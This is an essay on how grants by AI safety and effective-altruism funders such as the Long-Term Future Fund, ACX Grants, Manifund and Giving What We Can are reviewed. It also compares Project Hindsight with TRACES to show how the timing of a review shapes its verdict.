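Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One covered Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere counted the grant as more successful than expected. Even if the fund had paid $39,000 in each of those two years, each view would have cost it about 8 cents. Sempere said that views are not what matters most, and that he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to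 become a researcher or a donor.

The other assessment covered a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow for people interested in careful reasoning and effective altruism. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs. By then it ran 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, although he thought the case for the centre's wider impact was much the same as three years earlier.

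When a reader asked what "expected" meant, Sempere explained that he had judged each grant by its own stated purpose, or by something equally valuable if the plan had changed. A conference grant could therefore do as well as expected just because the conference took place, while an ambitious research project might fall short and still have achieved more. The categories measure whether grantees met expectations, so a donor can't add them up to find out how much good the fund did. In principle, a single grant could account for 99% of that good, even one in the "not as successful as hoped" row.

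The review found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to perform much better than those who had not, a pattern that a funder could use. But a funder who followed this rule strictly would make people work unpaid until they had proved themselves, which many can't afford. A colleague who read the private version found few surprises in it and thought that regular readers of the forums could have guessed most of the ratings. This may mean either that people in the field already know which grantees do well, or that Sempere's ratings partly reflected the grantees' reputations.

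Another reader thought the results looked too good, because a fund taking enough risk would have failed more often. That is possible. Suppose a cautious fund succeeds 80% of the time with grants worth 1 unit, and a bold fund succeeds 10% of the time with grants worth 20. The cautious fund produces 0.8 units per grant on average, and the bold fund produces 2. A donor who thinks the fund is equally likely to be either expects 1.4 units per grant. If the next grant fails, the fund is probably the bold one, and the donor's estimate should rise to about 1.8.

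But a useless fund's grants fail too, and if the donor thinks the fund is equally likely to be cautious, bold or useless, they expect 0.93 units per grant both before and after seeing a failure. Sempere added that few grantees are all-or-nothing bets. A research institute that will eventually have a large effect usually has some smaller ones first, so a long run without results should count against it.

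He kept the full version private and shared it with some of the fund's managers. He thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks, and that publicly judging them failures could distress them or lead others to treat them badly. His judgements were also speculative, and one mistake could do one person a lot of harm. These are good reasons not to name individuals who failed, but they apply much less to organisations with paid staff and millions of dollars. A reviewer can also protect individuals by publishing results for groups of similar grants.

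The head of the organisation that ran the fund welcomed the review and considered paying $2,000 for any future review that got enough votes from forum readers, whatever it concluded. That would protect reviewers who criticised the fund, but tying payment to votes would also reward them for being entertaining. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done something similar.

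### A game that nobody could find

In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund granted $100,000 to a small games company to make and market a game about the "stop button problem", which is that an AI system with a goal may have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Almost two years later, a reader of the fund's public database searched for the game and found no mention of it anywhere else. The company had released only one game, a city-building simulator from 2020, and had since abandoned it. The reader calculated that the same money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives.

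The manager who had recommended the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said they probably wouldn't make it today. Money was plentiful in mid-2022, some of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and good projects were hard to find. The manager added that most new software ventures produce nothing, and that $100,000 covers only two to five months of engineering at market salaries. The manager also wrote that donors who wanted analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's should give to global health charities instead.

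This is a fair defence of funding a risky project, but a weaker one of how the fund paid for it. Another of the fund's managers confirmed that it had paid without waiting for any intermediate results. If it had paid $25,000 for a playable prototype and the rest afterwards, it might have lost only a quarter of the money. The manager thought staged payments might have been a good idea, but warned that agreeing the criteria could double the time needed to assess an application. The fund could have demanded its money back, but the manager was reluctant when the developer seemed to have put in the promised hours.

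A finished game might have been hard to judge as well. Universal Paperclips, a game in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips, attracted over 450,000 players in 11 days. One person in the discussion knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it and concluded that it had almost no lasting effect. The manager who had recommended the $100,000 grant knew several people who had first met ideas about AI safety through the game, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000. A third person said that playing it had made a book on the subject easier to understand. Surveying people who work in the field to find out how many the game had influenced would give better evidence than relying on personal acquaintances.

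One missing game is weak evidence about the fund as a whole. Any fund that makes hundreds of risky grants will have some embarrassing failures, and this reader was looking for them. The reader claimed to have found many others, some worse, and the second manager asked for the list so the fund could compare it with grantees' progress reports.

That manager agreed that the fund should publish more reviews. It had already commissioned some, but was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach. The reviews may well have been poor, since the work is difficult and few people have experience with it. But when a fund keeps a review private because it dislikes the result, donors can't tell whether the review was bad or merely unwelcome. A fund can avoid this suspicion by promising, before a review starts, to publish it along with any reply the fund wants to make.

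Cost is a smaller obstacle to outside reviews than it seems. One commenter suggested spending 2% of a fund's money on them. A fund that grants $1 million a year would then have $60,000 to review three years of grants, enough to pay a skilled person for several months.

### Funders who report on themselves

The blogger Scott Alexander has been unusually open about how his grants turned out. He gave away about $3 million in two rounds, in late 2021 and early 2024, for projects that ranged from deworming drugs to AI safety. In 2025 he asked every grantee for an update, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers 73 of them, including those that failed. Two grantees had returned the money. Of the first 24 on the list, six sent no update that year, although some may have missed the request because it went to spam.

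Alexander had also lost track of some successes. One grantee had spent years repeating new psychology experiments to check their results, and had completed 11 before Alexander noticed the project was running. A funder that relies on what it happens to hear about its grantees will miss good results as well as bad ones.

A grant to a campaign in Seattle shows how easily an unclear result can be listed as a success. The campaigners wanted the city to adopt approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival system, instant-runoff voting, on the same ballot, and the rival narrowly won. Alexander wasn't sure whether to call this a success, but at the end of his review he listed the new voting system among his grantees' accomplishments. Although he reported all the facts, a reader who saw only the final list would think the campaign had won.

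The AI safety grant Alexander valued most went to Good Ancestors, an Australian lobbying group. He credited it with getting the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, and thought its achievements went a substantial way towards justifying the cost of the whole programme. But he was wary of that judgement, because lobbyists are good at sounding successful and politicians at making people feel heard. Other grantmakers had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing harm by drawing attention away from better ones.

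Alexander based his estimate of the whole programme's value on the companies his grantees had founded, which were worth about $50 million. An early investor typically gets about 5% of a company, so his share would have been $2.5 million. About a fifth of his grants went to such companies. If the other four fifths did equally well, they were worth $10 million, which brings the total to $12.5 million, about four times what he spent.

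He called this a sanity check, and it isn't reliable enough to be used as much more than that. One company, the prediction market Manifold, accounts for $22 million of the $50 million, and by 2025 it was struggling to find revenue. Without Manifold, the total falls to $7 million. The calculation also assumes that the charities did as well as the companies, which is what a donor would want to find out.

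Alexander drew several lessons. One was that people who answer emails quickly and write clearly tend to do well. Another was that he had usually been right when he doubted that a clever idea would lead anywhere. He drew these lessons after seeing the results, so they are best treated as guesses. He could test the first by scoring the next round's applicants for speed and clarity before he funds anyone.

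Manifund has published a more selective review. Richardson chose three favourite grants by its regrantors and three that seemed less suitable. The favourites were the first grant to Timaeus, $9,000 for the survey of AI safety research, and $37,000 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media noticed it. The less suitable grants were:

- $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which Richardson feared might help companies build more capable models
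- $250,000 to a new website from the Center for AI Safety, which the Center's own director recommended in his role as a regrantor
- $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group that Richardson thought might be growing too fast for its managers

Manifund deserves credit for publishing the second group. The director objected that his website had been running for only a couple of weeks, too short a time to judge it. Manifund also stressed that these were not necessarily bad grants, only poor uses of a programme that exists to find new projects early. None of the six is a plain failure like the missing game. The favourites cost $189,200 in total and the less suitable grants cost $550,000, so the results look better when measured by number of grants than by dollars spent.

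A list of successes doesn't show how many grants the funder made. A careless funder that makes 200 grants, each with a 2% chance of turning out well by luck, has a 76% chance of at least three successes, which is enough to make an attractive list. The list also doesn't show whether the successes would have happened anyway, or whether other grants did harm.

A hits-based funder can argue that one large success outweighs all its failures, as Manifund did with Timaeus. The argument is sound if no other grant did serious harm, but it depends entirely on the estimated value of that one success, so someone other than the funder should make the estimate.

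### Looking back 20 years or 50

Sempere, Alexander and Manifund started with grants and asked what came of them. A reviewer can also start with a success and trace it back to the research behind it. Two US government agencies did this in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions about basic research, which aims to extend knowledge without a particular use in mind.

The US Department of Defense wanted to know what it was getting for its research money. For *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of specialists searched 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris missile and a new cargo aircraft, for advances that earlier models had lacked. They traced these advances to 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it. One event was the 1957 discovery that a satellite's orbit can be calculated from the changing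 frequency of its radio signal during a single pass.

The teams classed 91% of the events as research in technology and 9% as science. They found very little sign that recent basic research had improved the weapons. When scientists worked on a problem the military had given them, the median time before the result went into a weapon's design was nine years. Some results of undirected basic research took 20 years or more.

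The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It traced five innovations, including the video recorder, the contraceptive pill and the electron microscope, and concluded that all five originated in research with no practical mission. About 70% of the events it traced were research of this kind.

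Project Hindsight counted only work done since the Second World War, a window of about 20 years. TRACES had no such limit, and 70% of its basic research events happened more than 20 years before the innovation they led to, so a 20-year window would have missed them.

The window can't explain the whole disagreement, though. In TRACES, 38% of the research classed as aimed at a particular use was also more than 20 years old. If all the events that were not basic research followed that pattern, cutting TRACES off at 20 years would reduce the share of basic research from 70% to 53%, still far above anything Project Hindsight found. The choice of cases probably mattered as well. An improved missile draws mostly on engineering, while a new invention such as the electron microscope is more likely to depend on recent science.

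Counting events also gives every event the same weight, so the transistor, which changed almost every weapon built after it, could count for no more than a better valve. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged much of this. It wrote that basic research had been of "immense value" over 50 years or more, and that uses of Newton's laws and similar theories would far outnumber the recent events if anyone counted them.

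Each agency reached a conclusion that suited it. Project Hindsight found that the Department of Defense had paid for more than 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons, and TRACES found that the kind of research the National Science Foundation supports was indispensable. In *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the military's more objective work. The Foundation did have a motive to find fault with Hindsight, but its objection to the 20-year window was still a good one.

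AI safety funders also have to choose how long after a grant to review it. A review after two years will tend to favour tests, policy briefs and training courses over theoretical research, because theory takes longer to become useful. The date of the review can also change the verdict on a single piece of work. A reviewer looking at the early work on RLHF in 2019 would have found a few interesting papers, but by 2023 the work had led to ChatGPT and people disagreed about whether it had done more harm than good. A funder can reduce this problem by reviewing the same grants more than once, for instance after two years and again after five.

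The final report on Project Hindsight pointed out that its teams had studied only successes. They could describe how useful research had come about, but not how often similar research had led nowhere. An AI safety funder could still learn a lot from tracing successes backwards. For example, it could pick ten safety practices that AI companies now use and trace who developed them and who paid for the work. If few of the ten led back to any philanthropic grant, that would be worrying, even if the funder's own grantees had met their targets.

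### Who should do the reviewing

The 2026 audit of talent programmes led to an argument about whether outsiders should review AI safety grants. The MATS staff member who replied to the audit wrote that an independent analysis was not necessarily better than Coefficient Giving's private investigations of its grantees. Coefficient Giving employs most of the field's best grantmakers. Judging a programme's effect requires a detailed understanding of new research and of how AI might cause a catastrophe, and even experts disagree about whether RLHF has helped.

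A critic saw this as an excuse. He complained that AI safety groups often say their field is unique and the usual rules don't apply to them, when almost everyone accepts that independent evaluations are better than in-house ones. He also argued that choosing grants and measuring their effects are different jobs. GiveWell, for example, decides whether to pay for treatments for children with diarrhoea, but relies on specialists to measure what the treatments achieve.

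The MATS staff member then said he would prefer an independent review to an internal one if a capable team did it. He would even have paid for an equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety if that had not been an obvious conflict of interest. But he worried that such a team would need experts in AI safety strategy, whom funders already struggle to hire. Someone who works in global health replied that expertise in AI safety doesn't make a person good at measuring impact, and that few people in AI safety have any training in how to do that.

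The two sides turned out to be closer than they had first seemed. They mostly disagreed about which kind of expertise is harder to do without, and that depends on the question. Someone skilled with data could find out how many MATS fellows and rejected applicants got jobs while knowing hardly anything about AI. But judging whether the fellows' research makes a catastrophe less likely takes a great deal of knowledge of AI, and an outsider would have to ask experts who disagree.

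The right reviewer also depends on whether a donor wants to compare grants or judge the whole portfolio. Suppose an internal reviewer rates grants on a ten-point scale with a typical random error of 1 point, and also rates every grant 1 point too high. An outside reviewer knows less and has a typical random error of 1.5 points, but no such bias. For a single grant, their typical total errors are similar, at 1.4 points for the insider and 1.5 for the outsider. Over 25 grants, the random errors mostly cancel out but the bias remains, so the insider's average is wrong by about 1 point and the outsider's by 0.3.

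If an insider overrates every grant by the same amount, the bias doesn't affect the order in which they rank the grants, and their ranking will be better than an outsider's. So Coefficient Giving's staff may well be the best people to decide which grantee deserves a renewal, yet be too generous to tell donors how well Coefficient Giving is doing.

Another participant suggested Coefficient Giving could start by publishing its own analyses of grants above $10 million. This would need no new organisation and little extra work. Other donors could check the reasoning, and applicants could see which programmes were worth their time. Staff might write the analyses less frankly if they knew grantees would read them, but they could remove confidential passages or publish after a delay.

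### Giving What We Can's evaluations

Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, has come closest to independently reviewing the funds themselves. In 2023 it evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy to decide whether to recommend them to its donors.

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, is frank about the Longview evaluation's lack of independence. Giving What We Can had proposed the fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written its public reports. The two organisations also belonged to the same legal entity. Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund's communications partway through the evaluation. It spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated that year, much of it on planning and correspondence.

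Longview showed the evaluators its internal procedures and some or all of the reasoning behind six of its past grants, with sensitive passages removed. For one grant in a technical area, the evaluators looked for a serious gap in the argument and found none, but they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key facts. For an older grant, they checked Longview's forecasts against public information and found that the grantee had done as well as predicted or better.

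The evaluators also found weaknesses. Longview made forecasts for only some grants, and checked them only when it renewed a grant. It usually discussed the case against a grant in its documents, but the reports that donors saw left this out. Giving What We Can accepted most of the blame for the omission because it had written those reports.

Townsend mainly reviewed Longview's decisions, which was a sensible use of ten days. The evaluators could see whether Longview had consulted good experts and considered other funders, but they had few results to examine. They thought Longview had better procedures than the Long-Term Future Fund, but said this didn't mean its grants did more good per dollar. They found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund, so they recommended both and planned to split their own catastrophic risk fund equally between them.

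The equal split is a reasonable response to not knowing which fund is better, but it isn't evidence that the two are equally good. Giving What We Can also split money equally between two animal welfare options that year, because it doubted that it could find a justifiable difference in the time available. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists both catastrophic risk funds among the charity's next priorities for re-evaluation, two years after it last looked at them.

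### Which grants to review

Even with more time, a reviewer has to choose which grants to examine. A fund asked to choose will offer its favourites, while a critic will look for grants that failed to deliver. A random sample avoids both problems but can easily miss the rare successes that are supposed to justify the fund's other grants. If 10 of a fund's 200 grants were large successes, a random sample of 30 would have a 19% chance of including none of them.

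A reviewer could ask the fund to name its ten best grants, then check all ten and another 30 drawn at random from the rest. Checking the ten would show whether the claimed successes are real and how much the fund contributed to them. The random sample would show what usually happens to the money, including how often grantees produce nothing and whether any of them did harm. The reviewer should read the original applications and decide what counts as success before looking at any results. They should also contact the grantees directly, since an internet search would miss unpublished work.
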